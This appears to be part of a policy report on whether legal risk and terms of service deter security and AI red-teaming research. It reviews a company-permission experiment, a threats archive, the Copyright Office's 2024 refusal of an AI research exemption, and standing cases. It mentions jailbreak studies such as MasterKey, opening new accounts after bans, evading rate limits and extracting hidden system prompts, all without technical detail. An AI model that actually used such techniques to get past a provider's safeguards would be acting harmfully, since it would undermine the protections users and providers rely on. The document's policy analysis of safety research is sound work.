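Surveys and interviews rely on people's own accounts of what they did or avoided and why. Records of behavior, such as whether a company answered a request, avoid some of the problems with self-report because they don't depend on what anyone remembers later. Few such records exist, and most show what companies did rather than what researchers gave up.

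### Asking 75 companies for permission

Gamero-Garrido and colleagues ran an experiment alongside their opinion survey to find out how easily researchers can get a company's consent to test its product, which greatly reduces their legal risk. They also wanted to check the Business Software Alliance's claim that almost all software companies already had processes for working with independent researchers.

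The team chose 75 companies that sold consumer electronics or software in the United States, from startups to some of the country's largest firms, and picked one popular product from each. Four researchers with established reputations sent the requests from their own email accounts. Two were professors, one of them tenured, and two were independent researchers, one in the United States and one in the European Union. The team assigned companies to the four researchers at random.

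About half the emails mentioned the DMCA. Three of the four researchers sent a registered letter to the legal department of any company that did not reply, but the American independent researcher chose not to. The team therefore could not confirm that 14 of that researcher's companies had received the request. The post office also returned two of the European researcher's letters. The team excluded these 16 companies, along with six others whose exchanges it had ended itself, usually because the company wanted a phone call and the experiment allowed only written replies. That left 53 companies.

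| Outcome | Academic researchers | Independent researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Granted | 13 | 2 |
| Rejected | 5 | 0 |
| Replied but never decided | 7 | 3 |
| No reply | 8 | 15 |
| Companies analyzed | 33 | 20 |
| Companies excluded | 5 | 17 |

Companies granted 39% of the academics' requests and 10% of the independent researchers', a gap that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.028). These figures exclude some companies, including 16 where delivery of the request was not confirmed, all of them in the independent researchers' group. The gap is almost the same across all 75 companies, where the academics got permission from 13 of 38 (34%) and the independent researchers from 2 of 37 (5%).

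It is less certain that affiliation caused the difference. At least 17 of the 20 independent requests in the analysis came from one person in Europe, so the comparison is largely between two professors and that person. The companies the academics asked were also more likely to have a public policy on reporting security flaws (15 of 33, against 3 of the 20 that independent researchers asked), and companies with such a policy granted permission somewhat more often. Random assignment should even out such differences on average, but it often doesn't in samples this small.

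Of the 15 companies that gave permission, 13 attached conditions, and four-fifths wanted advance warning of what the researcher found. Two required a nondisclosure agreement. Four requested editorial control over the published report, and one company insisted on "sole discretion" over what could appear. Accepting editorial control makes a researcher safer from a lawsuit, but it lets the company keep the finding from the public, which is one of the losses that people who worry about chilling effects want to prevent.

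Companies rarely refused outright. More often they did not answer, or someone promised to ask a colleague and never wrote again. One approval took eight months. Getting no answer leaves a researcher in an awkward position, because the company knows who is interested in its product but has not agreed to anything.

The experiment measured how willing companies were to give permission. It didn't measure how researchers respond when they don't get it, or what companies do to those who test without it, and a company that ignores a stranger's email might ignore the testing too. The results still weaken the suggestion that researchers who fear the law should simply ask first. They also count against the Business Software Alliance's claim, since only 18 of the 53 companies had a public policy on reporting flaws. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with AI companies.

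The team saw some deterrence among its own recruits. Two academics and an independent researcher had been willing to send requests but then withdrew. Two of the three feared retribution from companies, because they or their staff often dealt with manufacturers, which also funded some of their projects. Three people is a tiny number, but the team observed the withdrawals as they happened instead of relying on people's memories years later.

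The two researchers seem to have feared for their funding and working relationships, which a promise not to sue would not protect. They gave up a request for permission, not a product test. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues point out that a refusal could have hurt their chances of doing real research on that product later, which may be why few researchers ask for permission.

### A public record of threats

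disclose.io keeps an archive called *Research Threats*, which lists legal threats against good-faith security researchers. In July 2026 it had 75 confirmed incidents dating back to 2000. Some were severe. After a programmer in Germany reported a flaw in a company's software in 2021, police searched his home and took his computers, and a court later fined him 3,000 euros. In Malta, police raided the homes of students who had emailed a company about flaws in its timetable app.

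Many of these entries, unlike anonymous interviews, name the people involved and link to letters or news reports that others can check. They also show what happened to the research. In 2013, the High Court in London stopped Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham from publishing flaws that let an attacker start Volkswagen cars, but the paper came out two years later. In 2021, conference organizers canceled Raphaël Rigo's talk on Xerox printers an hour before it was due to start, citing pending legal action. Rigo gave the talk that April. Carrier IQ, a maker of phone software, withdrew a legal threat after bad publicity. Other work seems to have been lost for good, such as a 2007 talk on security problems in HID Global's wireless identification products, which the archive lists as unpublished.

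The archive is a poor guide to how often companies threaten researchers. In the 2017 survey, 24 of 110 respondents had received a legal threat. The archive has only about 55 entries worldwide up to that time, so most threats probably never reach it. A threat usually becomes known because the researcher resists it or a journalist hears of it. Researchers who quietly delete their notes after a lawyer's letter leave no public record, so the archive is likely to miss the threats that worked best. It also contains a few errors, such as two entries for one Missouri case and a 2019 date for a Budapest arrest that was followed by a protest in 2017.

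The companies in these entries seldom cited their terms of service, but some did. For example, Good Technology, which sold software for managing phones, told researchers that its license prohibited reverse engineering, and Impero Software, which makes classroom software, accused a researcher of breaching its user agreement. The archive focuses on legal threats and leaves out ordinary account bans, though it does include a case in which Chase Bank canceled the credit cards of Chad Scira, who had shown the bank a flaw in its rewards program, and of a member of his family. None of the 75 incidents concerns testing an AI model. AI evaluators may still have received threats, but the account suspensions that Longpre and colleagues know of would not normally be listed.

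A separate list in the archive covers ten canceled talks, and the maintainers use it to correct rumors. When Raoul Chiesa canceled a talk on flaws in cash machines in 2010, for example, early reports blamed threats from the manufacturers. Chiesa said nobody had made any threats and the problem was logistical. When research disappears, outsiders can easily blame lawyers who had no part in it.

### Before and after the law changed

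If legal risk deters research, research should increase after the risk falls. The risk to U.S. researchers fell with a DMCA exemption for security testing in 2016, the *Van Buren* decision in 2021 and the Justice Department's charging policy in 2022. No study appears to have compared the amount of research before and after any of these changes. Shortly after the exemption began, Bonderud (2016) predicted that it might lead to more testing. Xiao and colleagues write that the long-discussed legal risks have in some respects considerably improved, but they are assessing the law rather than researchers' response to it.

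The threats archive is a weak substitute. It has 51 entries from before October 28, 2016, when the DMCA exemption took effect, and 24 from after, a fall from about 3.2 a year to 2.5. But the yearly number varies a great deal, and 26 of the entries date from 2011 to 2015. The later fall could be due to the spread of bug bounties, or to volunteers spending less time on the archive. It could also reflect stronger deterrence, since researchers who grew more cautious and tested fewer products would receive fewer threats.

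The same problem affects the entries around the 2022 charging policy. Leaving out the misdated Budapest case, there are 12 from the four years before the policy and seven from the four years after. But the policy applies only to federal prosecutors, and none of the 12 earlier entries describes a federal prosecution, so the policy could not have directly prevented any of them. Three of the seven later cases took place in Germany, Poland and Malta, where U.S. policy has no force.

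Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, described the policy's history at a 2026 conference. According to *How Hackers Helped the DOJ Protect Security Researchers*, he repeated the department's statement that it had "never been interested in prosecuting good faith computer security research as a crime." If that is true, the policy changed researchers' expectations more than prosecutors' decisions. Its effect would then hardly appear in court records and would show up instead in the projects researchers chose, which nobody counted.

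AI evaluators have gained less from these changes than security researchers have. Bailey thinks it is unsettled how the CFAA applies to research on AI models, because it is hard to say whether a jailbreak counts as unauthorized access when the computer is meant to take commands from its users. Even a good study of the 2022 policy might therefore reveal little about AI evaluation.

Belgium offers a better opportunity for comparison because it planned to introduce a legal framework for well-meaning researchers on February 15, 2023, according to *New legal framework for reporting IT vulnerabilities* by the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, a government agency. The agency's *Annual Report 2023* states that it helped coordinate the disclosure of 98 flaws that year. Without a figure for 2022, nobody can tell whether that was an increase. Even an increase would be hard to interpret, because the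 framework lets people look for flaws but also requires them to report what they find. Someone who used to tell only the company may now tell the government as well, which would raise the count without any additional research.

It is too early to look for an effect in the United Kingdom. The government announced in May 2026 that it would update the Computer Misuse Act as part of a National Security Bill, but it had not yet published a draft, according to The Record's *UK moves to shield security researchers in cybercrime law overhaul*. In The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, sources briefed on the plans said the legal defense would cover only scanning of internet-facing systems, and researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a flaw, before confirming that it was real. Only British nationals with a particular accreditation would qualify.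 About 300 people hold it, or 0.4% of the sector's workforce.

If Parliament passes a law like this and research does not increase, that will be weak evidence against deterrence, because the law will have left nearly everyone's risk unchanged. An increase might also be misleading. Industry bodies told The Record that some British firms already route sensitive research through countries with clearer laws. A better law could bring that work back to Britain, increasing British research without increasing the world's total.

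### Counting AI red-teaming papers

If terms of service deter AI evaluators, they should also reduce the number of published papers on models with restrictive terms. No one appears to have published a yearly count of AI red-teaming papers that separates tests of open-weight models from tests of closed ones. The belief that evaluators concentrate on a few models is still based on an impression from 2024.

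Counting papers would require some difficult decisions. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, developed jailbreaks on open-weight models and then tried them on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, so their paper belongs under both open-weight and proprietary models. Some papers come from the AI companies' own staff or from researchers with permission, who did not risk a ban. A count would also miss cases where evaluators narrowed their studies, because a paper that tests mild prompts counts the same as one that tests severe prompts.

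Even without a count, the literature is clearly large, and it includes kinds of research that Davidson and colleagues found the companies' terms would prohibit. An AI company could argue that its terms hardly deter anyone, since evaluators ran the prohibited tests, published under their own names and mostly kept their accounts.

This is a good argument against the claim that terms of service have stopped most of the research. If nearly every evaluator were afraid, it would be hard to explain why so many describe in public how they broke the rules. Each paper also gives other evaluators less reason to be afraid. A doctoral student who has read fifty papers on jailbreaking commercial chatbots has reason to think a ban is unlikely and, on Penney's account of conformity, may come to see such work as normal.

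The usual reply is that counting published papers doesn't reveal how many studies the terms prevented. If 500 papers were published, evaluators might have wanted to write 520, or 1,000. Growth in the number of papers doesn't rule out deterrence either, because interest in AI has risen so quickly that the number could multiply even if the terms stopped a third of studies every year.

That reply is correct, but it is not evidence of deterrence, because it would be equally true of a field in which nobody had ever been afraid. Showing that papers are missing requires some estimate of how many there would have been without the restrictions.

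The decision rule given earlier suggests two ways to test whether bans deter research. A ban harms most the people whose other work depends on the same account, so if bans deter research, these people should write a smaller share of the papers on closed models than of the papers on open-weight ones. Papers on a company's models should also become more common after it promises not to ban evaluators, compared with papers on the models of companies that made no such promise. OpenAI's limited safe harbor of 2024 made this second comparison possible, but nobody appears to have published one. For now, the size of the literature makes near-total deterrence implausible, but a substantial minority of studies could still have been lost.

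### Patents and follow-on research

Economists have compared survey evidence with evidence from behavior for patents and related restrictions on biological research, and the two partly disagree. Patents resemble usage policies in some ways, since academics often infringe them unknowingly and patent owners rarely pursue the infringers.

*View from the Bench* (Walsh, Cho and Cohen, 2005) surveyed academic biomedical researchers in the United States. Of 381 respondents, none had abandoned a project because of someone else's patent, and only about 1% had delayed one. One likely reason is that just 5% regularly checked whether patents covered what they used. The respondents had more trouble getting materials, such as cell lines, from other laboratories.

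*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) used citations to study how license terms affect follow-on research. DuPont held rights over certain genetically engineered mice, and its licenses limited how scientists could share the animals and gave it a claim on later commercial products. In the late 1990s, the U.S. National Institutes of Health negotiated agreements that relaxed these terms for academics. The study compared citations to papers on the affected mice with citations to papers on similar mice that the agreements did not cover. Follow-on research increased after the agreements, and much of the increase came from researchers who were new to the area or pursued new lines of work.

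Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, studied human genes that the company Celera had sequenced before the public Human Genome Project reached them. Celera protected this data with contracts rather than patents. Academics could use it for free but could not redistribute it, and companies had to negotiate a license for commercial use. The restrictions on each gene ended once the public project had sequenced it too, at most about two years later. Even so, Celera's hold on these genes led to roughly 20 to 30% less later research and product development.

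The survey could have missed effects like these because it covered projects that scientists had considered. A biologist who never took up mouse genetics because the animals were hard to obtain would have had no abandoned project to report. Murray and her co-authors found that newcomers to the field accounted for much of the increase. An AI survey could easily have the same gap if it covered studies that red teamers had dropped but left out people who never became red teamers.

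But the studies also examined different restrictions. Walsh and his co-authors asked about patents, DuPont's licenses affected access to the mice themselves, and Celera's restrictions were contractual. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, later compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones and found no sizable effect of patents on later research. So for patents alone, the survey and the evidence on behavior agree fairly well.

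Terms of service are probably closer to DuPont's and Celera's restrictions than to patents, because an AI company can cut off access and a patent owner usually cannot. That is a reason to take the possibility of lost research seriously even if few evaluators report abandoning a study. But the comparison does not show how much research was lost, because an evaluator can usually open an account in minutes and decide later whether to break the terms, while many scientists who wanted DuPont's mice had to deal with the license before they could begin.

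## How the US Copyright Office and courts judged this evidence

The U.S. Copyright Office and federal courts have also had to decide whether claims of deterrence were supported well enough to act on. The Copyright Office does this every three years, when it reviews requests for exemptions from DMCA section 1201. Courts do it when people sue over a law that they say has deterred them. Both apply legal tests that are narrower than the question of whether researchers are deterred, so a ruling against researchers does not mean that no researcher gave up work.

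### The test for an exemption

The Librarian of Congress grants three-year exemptions on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) lists four requirements for an exemption. The request must involve copyrighted works, the planned use must not infringe copyright, Section 1201 must be what prevents or hinders that use, and the harm must be happening already or be likely to happen within three years. Supporters must show by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, that the request meets all four.

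This standard is hard to meet for anyone trying to prove that research did not take place. The Register looks for "distinct, verifiable and measurable impacts", and inconvenience or individual cases are not enough. One abandoned study would probably fall short, as would a general statement that the law makes people nervous.

The causation requirement is even harder for AI evaluators to meet. The Register has to disregard harm from another source, however serious. The Librarian also cannot release anyone from a contract, so a company could still enforce its terms of service against a researcher who had an exemption.

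### Security research since 2015

In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2015), the Register recommended an exemption for security research despite the Business Software Alliance's complaint that the evidence was thin. The 2017 survey later tried to answer that complaint. The exemption covered consumer devices, voting machines, cars and some medical devices, although most of it took effect only a year later.

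Under the test, this meant the Register thought section 1201 was probably harming security research. The finding was yes-or-no, so it does not measure how much research the law had prevented. Supporters only had to show that harm was more likely than not, so the Business Software Alliance could have been right that the evidence was thin and still have lost.

The Office later widened the exemption. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2018) removed the limit to particular kinds of device and a requirement to work in a "controlled environment", which researchers had found unclear. Its *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2021) removed a condition that the research violate no other law. Under that condition, a researcher who violated the CFAA would have lost the copyright exemption as well.

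Renewals are weaker evidence than the original decision because nobody has to prove again that researchers are deterred. Since 2018 the Office has used a streamlined process in which petitioners explain why they still need an exemption, and the Register recommends renewal unless someone raises a substantial objection. Blaze and Bellovin's *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201* asked for another renewal in 2026, and the Register intends to recommend it.

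### The 2024 petition for AI research

Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an AI exemption that would permit getting around access controls on generative AI models to study bias. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and OpenPolicy supported the petition and asked the Office to broaden it to cover "trustworthiness" research in general, including tests for discrimination, sexual imagery and other harmful outputs.

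A group of academics led by Kevin Klyman also supported the proposed exemption. Shayne Longpre, the lead author of the 2024 safe harbor paper, was on the panel at the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing Class 4* (2024). The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner sent letters stressing the value of AI safety research. Hardly anyone in the proceeding disputed that value, but the petitioners had to prove something else.

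The opponents were a software trade group, two bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and associations representing film, music, video game and news companies. They argued that the proposal was too broad, that its supporters had not identified any technical lock they needed to break, and that the real obstacle was the contract with the service. Steven Englund, who spoke for the film, music, game and news associations, said that if worry about violating a service's terms was stopping projects, "nothing else is going to matter", because the Office could not protect researchers from contract liability.

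The opponents therefore nearly agreed with researchers that terms of service deter research. But their position is weak evidence of deterrence, because blaming those terms helped them defeat the petition and they had no particular knowledge of how AI evaluators choose projects.

### The evidence of deterrence

The Hacking Policy Council cited the most specific evidence, a paper on jailbreaking by Gelei Deng and colleagues called *MasterKey*. The team left Ernie, a chatbot made by the Chinese company Baidu, out of its main experiments because Baidu had optimized it for Chinese rather than English, and because repeated failed jailbreaks led to account suspension, which made extensive trials infeasible. The team did run a smaller test on Ernie, but limited its scope because of the risk of suspension and caps on how often a user can send requests.

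This is unusually good evidence of a narrowed study, because the researchers recorded in the paper what they had cut and why. It also shows that such a loss can be modest, since the same team tested jailbreaks on two OpenAI models and on Microsoft's and Google's chatbots without reporting any trouble. The Register, Shira Perlmutter, accepted the paper as some evidence that account controls and rate limits hinder research. But the researchers had not written that they would have bypassed Baidu's controls if section 1201 had allowed it, or that the law worried them.

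Supporters also cited Marcus and Southen's article about Midjourney. Perlmutter again saw some evidence that account controls affect research, but noted that Southen had finished the project anyway. She wanted to know how the cost of such bans compared with a typical research budget. That is a fair question, because a sum that would stop a student might not matter to a funded laboratory.

Perlmutter found no specific example in the safe harbor paper of research that section 1201 had stopped. The paper cited security researchers' past need for an exemption, OpenAI's accusation that the *New York Times* had hacked its model, and a petition for an AI exemption. She rejected all three as evidence of deterrence. Security researchers had asked for protection for different work on a different record, OpenAI's accusation was not clearly about section 1201, and filing a petition cannot prove its claim.

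She did not require examples of lawsuits or threatening letters. But she thought a section 1201 claim against these researchers would probably fail, so she wanted concrete evidence of the effects of their fear. She also listed several published studies that had tested jailbreaks on commercial chatbots with no apparent harm to the researchers.

Her discussion of the evidence does not mention Boucher, who gave section 1201 as the main reason for not opening a second account to retest a flaw. One person's experience would probably not have met the standard anyway.

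### Why the Register refused

Perlmutter recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian of Congress adopted her recommendations in *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024).

Her first reason was that an exemption would not solve the problem. A security researcher who buys a car has a copy of its software and doesn't need the manufacturer's permission once the law allows breaking the encryption. But an AI evaluator who tests a hosted chatbot has to keep using the company's servers. Even with an exemption, the company can close the account, limit the number of requests or change the model halfway through the study. Perlmutter also quoted the academics' own statement that the risk of losing an account "by itself may dissuade researchers."

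The supporters' proposed wording had a similar weakness. Like the security exemption, it required authorization from a computer system's owner or operator, and evaluators who have that authorization don't need an exemption.

Her second reason was that the research probably doesn't violate section 1201 in the first place. She considered three kinds of control:

- **Accounts.** Hacking a login system could violate section 1201. But most district courts have held that using valid credentials is not circumvention, even without authorization. Perlmutter thought that opening a new account after a ban fell on the lawful side of that line.
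- **Rate limits.** Researchers who space out their requests to stay under a limit are complying with it. Those who switch internet addresses are probably not circumventing an effective control either.
- **Safeguards against harmful output.** A countless variety of prompts pass through the filters in normal use, so the filters do not control access to a copyrighted work. A jailbreak prompt goes through the same process as any other prompt, even if it defeats the purpose of the safeguard.

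These conclusions apply only to section 1201. Perlmutter added that she was not approving of researchers opening new accounts after a ban, which a company could still treat as a breach of contract.

### A finding about cause

Perlmutter based the refusal on the cause of the harm. She wrote that terms of service and companies' enforcement of them were what restricted the research. She did not find that evaluators were undeterred, so a company that cites the refusal as proof that its terms deter nobody has misread it.

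Her statement is also not strong proof that terms of service deter research. She described parts of the record as thin, and her task was to decide whether section 1201 was responsible, not to measure the effect of contracts. She had the same few papers and statements as everyone else, and no survey of AI evaluators. Her recommendation adds little about how much research was lost, except the *MasterKey* example.

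NTIA, which the Register must consult, reached a different conclusion from the same record. It agreed that opening new accounts and getting around rate limits do not violate section 1201, but it thought that jailbreaking a model to extract the hidden instructions a company has told it not to reveal does. It also believed the academics' statements that section 1201 had a chilling effect apart from the risk of account bans. Perlmutter considered these statements too vague, since the academics gave no example of a study dropped because of section 1201.

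NTIA also argued that section 1201 could still harm research that a contract forbids, because breaking a contract may carry a lower penalty than violating section 1201. Under the decision rule given earlier, removing the legal risk can allow a study to go ahead even if the risk of a ban remains. But the supporters had not identified any study that would have gone ahead with an exemption. Perlmutter's objection also still applies: if section 1201 doesn't cover the research, the extra risk is mostly a mistaken belief.

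An exemption might still have reassured evaluators who held that belief, but Perlmutter worried that it would also imply that similar, unexempted work was illegal. Her explanation of why the law probably doesn't apply could reassure them without that risk, if they hear about it.

Supporters of the petition welcomed that part of the decision. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* calls the reasoning good news because the Office clarified that common AI research techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* also says the decision reduced the legal risk, although it fell short of the protection HackerOne had wanted. Both groups had campaigned for the petition, so they had reason to present the outcome favorably. If they are right about the risk, evaluators who had feared section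 1201 should have become somewhat bolder after October 2024, but nobody appears to have checked whether they did.

### The review due to end in 2027

Perlmutter invited supporters to try again with better evidence. The next review is under way, and its exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). On October 28, 2026, the Office announced that it had grouped the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes.

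In *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, Gayed (2026) counts 25 such petitions and describes six of the classes: captioning, disc playback, smart TVs, repair and two for video games. None of the six is about AI research, but one or more of the other four could be.

Supporters must file their first round of evidence by December 7, 2026, and opponents have until February 22, 2027. An AI petition would face much the same difficulty as in 2024, since evaluators still test hosted models on companies' servers. To succeed, it would probably need to name studies that section 1201 kept researchers from completing, and argue more convincingly that the law covers them.

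### Fear as a reason to sue

Federal courts consider deterrence when they decide whether a person may sue. A plaintiff must have standing, which requires an actual or imminent injury that the court could remedy. People who give up lawful activity because they fear a law often argue that the loss is itself an injury.

The Supreme Court rejected a broad version of this argument in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972). The plaintiffs objected to the U.S. Army's collection of information on civilian political activity, which they said discouraged people from speaking freely. The Court held, five to four, that a subjective chill was no substitute for "specific present objective harm" or a threat of specific future harm. The plaintiffs' lawyer had conceded that they were not intimidated themselves, and argued that they represented millions of less courageous people.

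In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the plaintiffs were lawyers, journalists and human rights workers who had changed their behavior because they feared that the government would intercept their international calls and emails under a surveillance law. Some had paid to travel abroad and speak to people in person. The Court, again divided five to four, held that they lacked standing because the interception they feared was not "certainly impending." It reasoned that they could not create an injury by spending money to avoid a hypothetical one, since otherwise almost anyone could gain standing.

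A social scientist would see those trips as better evidence of deterrence than a questionnaire, because the trips cost the travelers money. The Court asked whether the threat was sufficiently certain, not whether people reacted to it, so it could rule against the travelers without doubting that they were afraid. *Laird* and *Clapper* are therefore poor evidence that fear has little effect on behavior.

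### The Sandvig case

Christian Sandvig, three other university researchers and a media company persuaded a court that their fear of prosecution was credible. They challenged the CFAA under the First Amendment in 2016, represented by the American Civil Liberties Union. The researchers wanted to find out whether housing and hiring websites discriminate by race or sex. They feared prosecution because their methods included creating false profiles, which the websites' terms of service prohibited.

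In 2018 Judge John Bates of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., held that the researchers had standing to challenge the CFAA. People who challenge a criminal law before being charged must show that they intend to do something the Constitution arguably protects, that the law arguably forbids it, and that they face a credible threat of prosecution. The researchers had specific plans, prosecutors had previously brought CFAA charges based on terms-of-service violations, and the government had not clearly ruled out doing so again. Bates dismissed most of the claims but allowed a free speech claim by Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, who planned to test hiring websites with fictitious accounts.

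The test depends on a plaintiff's plans and the government's conduct, so Bates did not need to decide how many researchers the CFAA had deterred, or even whether these two would have given up. Researchers with specific plans can therefore meet the test more easily than those who have quietly chosen a safer topic.

In March 2020 Bates ruled that violating a consumer website's terms of service is not, by itself, a crime under the CFAA. He wrote that a contrary reading risked turning "each website into its own criminal jurisdiction." Because the planned research was not a crime under the CFAA, he dismissed the case as moot and never decided whether the First Amendment protected the research. Wilson and Mislove did not formally win, but they got the answer they needed. The decision did not bind other courts, but the Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA the following year in *Van Buren*.

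The case offers AI evaluators little help against account bans, the penalty they are most likely to face. The researchers could sue because they feared government prosecution, and the First Amendment limits what governments may do. It does not generally stop a private company from closing an account, so an evaluator who fears only a ban would have no similar claim, even if that fear is reasonable.

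## How well self-reports measure deterrence

Most of the evidence that legal risk deters research comes from self-reports. Some errors in these reports make deterrence look more common than it is and others hide it, so discounting every survey figure would be a mistake.

### Who answers

People with a grievance are more likely to answer surveys, so the results overstate deterrence. For example, a researcher who has received a lawyer's letter is probably more likely to complete a questionnaire about legal threats. This error is probably smaller in the 2017 survey than in Doe and Whittaker's, because the 2017 invitation did not mention the law.

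People who are proud of not being afraid may also be keen to answer surveys. For *An Empirical Analysis of the Chilling Effect* (1986), Renas, Hartmann and Walker asked the managing editors of 1,688 American newspapers how willing they would be to publish risky stories under different libel rules, and got 206 usable replies (12.2%). They expected fearful editors to reply and perhaps exaggerate, but several editors had also told them firmly that libel law played no part in their decisions. They thought these opposing biases would at least partly cancel out, but couldn't check. The sample matched the country's newspapers in circulation and region, but this is weak evidence that the replies were representative, because a newspaper's circulation is a poor guide to how much its editor fears a libel suit.

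Surveys of working researchers understate deterrence because they miss people who left the field or never entered it. *Measuring Censorship is Difficult. Stopping it May Be Harder* (2023), a summary of a paper on censorship in science, describes measuring censorship as capturing studies nobody published and possibilities nobody explored.

Deterrence can appear to fall when researchers leave. Ithaka S+R's *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers* (2026) reports a fall 2025 survey of researchers at U.S. academic institutions, with 4,003 responses. Eleven percent said that government policies restricting research were compelling them to look for jobs elsewhere. If the most affected people leave academia, a later survey of those who remain could find less deterrence even though nothing has improved.

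### The silent majority of the 2017 survey

In the 2017 survey by Gamero-Garrido and colleagues, 42 of the 110 respondents (38%) agreed that legal concerns had made them decide against a target. The other 1,259 people invited did not answer that question. The share among everyone invited could therefore be anywhere from 3% (42 of 1,369), if none of them had avoided a target for legal reasons, to 95% (1,301 of 1,369), if all of them had.

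The usual margin of error for 110 respondents, about 9 percentage points either way, isn't useful here because it accounts only for chance in a random sample, and these respondents selected themselves.

The true share is very unlikely to be as low as 3% or as high as 95%. It could be 3% only if everyone who had avoided a target answered the survey and just 5% of everyone else did. A true share of 95% would mean that everyone who had not avoided a target answered, but only 3% of those who had. The invitation did not mention the law, so it is unlikely to have divided people so sharply. Most people who did not answer probably ignored it for the reasons people ignore any survey.

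To narrow the range, we have to assume something about who answers. Suppose people who had avoided a target were k times as likely to answer as people who had not. The 42 and the 68 other respondents then imply a true share of

(42 / k) / (42 / k + 68).

| Assumption | Share who had avoided a target |
|---|---|
| Nobody who stayed silent had avoided a target | 3% |
| Those who had were three times as likely to answer (k = 3) | 17% |
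| Twice as likely (k = 2) | 24% |
| Equally likely (k = 1) | 38% |
| Half as likely (k = 0.5) | 55% |
| Everybody who stayed silent had avoided a target | 95% |

Because the invitation was neutral, allowing for a twofold difference in response rates in either direction seems generous, and it puts the share between 24% and 55%. This is a judgment, and someone who thinks grievances matter more could reasonably prefer a lower limit of 17%. If we also assume that legal worries never made anyone less likely to answer, the upper limit falls to 38%. That assumption may not hold, because a researcher who is afraid of lawyers may not want to describe past work on a stranger's web form.

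Some of the people invited were not vulnerability researchers. Of the 158 people who opened the survey, 19 (12%) did not confirm that they studied vulnerabilities. If the same share of those who never opened it were outside the field, about 1,200 researchers would remain, and the extreme limits would be 3.5% and 94%. Outsiders were probably more likely than researchers to ignore the email, so their share may be higher. Even if they made up half the list, the limits would be 6% and 90%. The middle rows of the table would not change, because the formula doesn't use the number of people invited.

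The team could have replaced some of these assumptions with data by choosing 100 people from the list at random and following up with phone calls and payments. Suppose 80 had answered and 25 of those had avoided a target. The share among the 100 would then be between 25% and 45%, depending on the 20 who didn't answer, and the range for the whole list would be somewhat wider to allow for chance. Following up persistently with 100 people would have given a better estimate of how common deterrence is than sending a single email to 1,369.

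### Why an answer may be wrong

Respondents who want legal reform have a reason to stress their fear, which makes deterrence look greater than it is. Anyone who received the CyberUp Campaign's questionnaire could see which answers would help the campaign.

Other respondents may withhold information. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that a sensitive question distorts an answer only under four conditions. The respondent must have some person or group in mind, think they could learn the answer, believe they prefer a particular answer, and expect bad consequences for giving a different one. An evaluator who thinks a company might trace the responses meets all four. That evaluator may deny having jailbroken the company's model and then be unable to mention a follow-up study they dropped for fear of a ban, which would lead the survey to understate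 deterrence.

Blair and colleagues also estimated the size of such distortions. They compared answers to direct questions with results from 30 years of list experiments, which let people answer a sensitive question without revealing their own answer. The gap was typically under 10 percentage points, and close to zero on some subjects. Most subjects were political, such as vote buying and racial prejudice, so the result is only a rough guide to surveys of researchers. It also may not cover people who exaggerate to help a cause, since they usually face no penalty for answering honestly. Still, the result suggests that nonresponse is a bigger problem than distortion in the 2017 survey.

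Pacific Standard's *The Chilling Effect Is Real* describes a telephone survey of Muslim Americans in which 77.2% said they knew no other Muslims who had changed what they did online to avoid surveillance. The article contrasts this with a fall in search traffic after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about U.S. government surveillance, and suggests that respondents may have been unwilling to voice dissent on the phone. But Muslim Americans made up only a small part of that traffic, so the respondents may have been telling the truth.

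Memory errors can make self-reports understate or overstate deterrence. A researcher who rejects an idea within ten minutes because the terms forbid it will probably have forgotten it a year later. A frightening letter is much easier to remember, and its recipient may come to blame it for a change of topic that had more ordinary causes. Asking whether something has "ever" happened makes both errors worse because the question covers a whole career.

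Leading questions usually overstate deterrence, so the 2017 team hid its legal question among decoys. But questions about fear can also miss people who were deterred. Elizabeth Stoycheff studied how surveillance affects people's willingness to comment online. Reason reports that even people who thought most others shared their opinion were less likely to comment if they believed the surveillance was necessary. Similarly, an evaluator who considers a usage policy reasonable may drop a study without feeling afraid, and would truthfully answer "no" if asked about fear.

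The term "chilling effect" is also ambiguous. *Online chilling effects in England and Wales* surveyed more than 200 journalists and bloggers about libel and privacy law and found that they interpreted the term in different ways. Questions about particular acts, such as whether a respondent canceled a test in the past year, are safer.

When researchers drop a project for several reasons, a survey can overstate or understate the effect of legal risk, depending on how it counts those reasons. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues observe that researchers may be unable to untangle their reasons. Suppose a study ends because the grant was small, the university's lawyer was slow, and the account was too valuable to risk. A survey that counts every mention of legal risk will attribute the whole loss to it, while one that counts only the main reason may attribute none of it, even if a promise of protection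 would have saved the study.

Broad outcome measures overstate the damage. A researcher who says fear "affected" their work may have dropped a project or only taken their name off the paper. The newspaper study shows how much the definition matters. Renas and colleagues compared editors' willingness to publish under two legal standards. Under actual malice, an official must prove that the newspaper knew a story was false or recklessly ignored the truth. Under strict liability, even a careful newspaper is liable for a false story. The study counted editors as chilled if the change to strict liability reduced their willingness to publish by any amount on a scale from 0 to 10, and 36% to 50% of editors met that definition, depending on the story. But the share who were absolutely willing to publish fell by only 14 to 29 percentage points.

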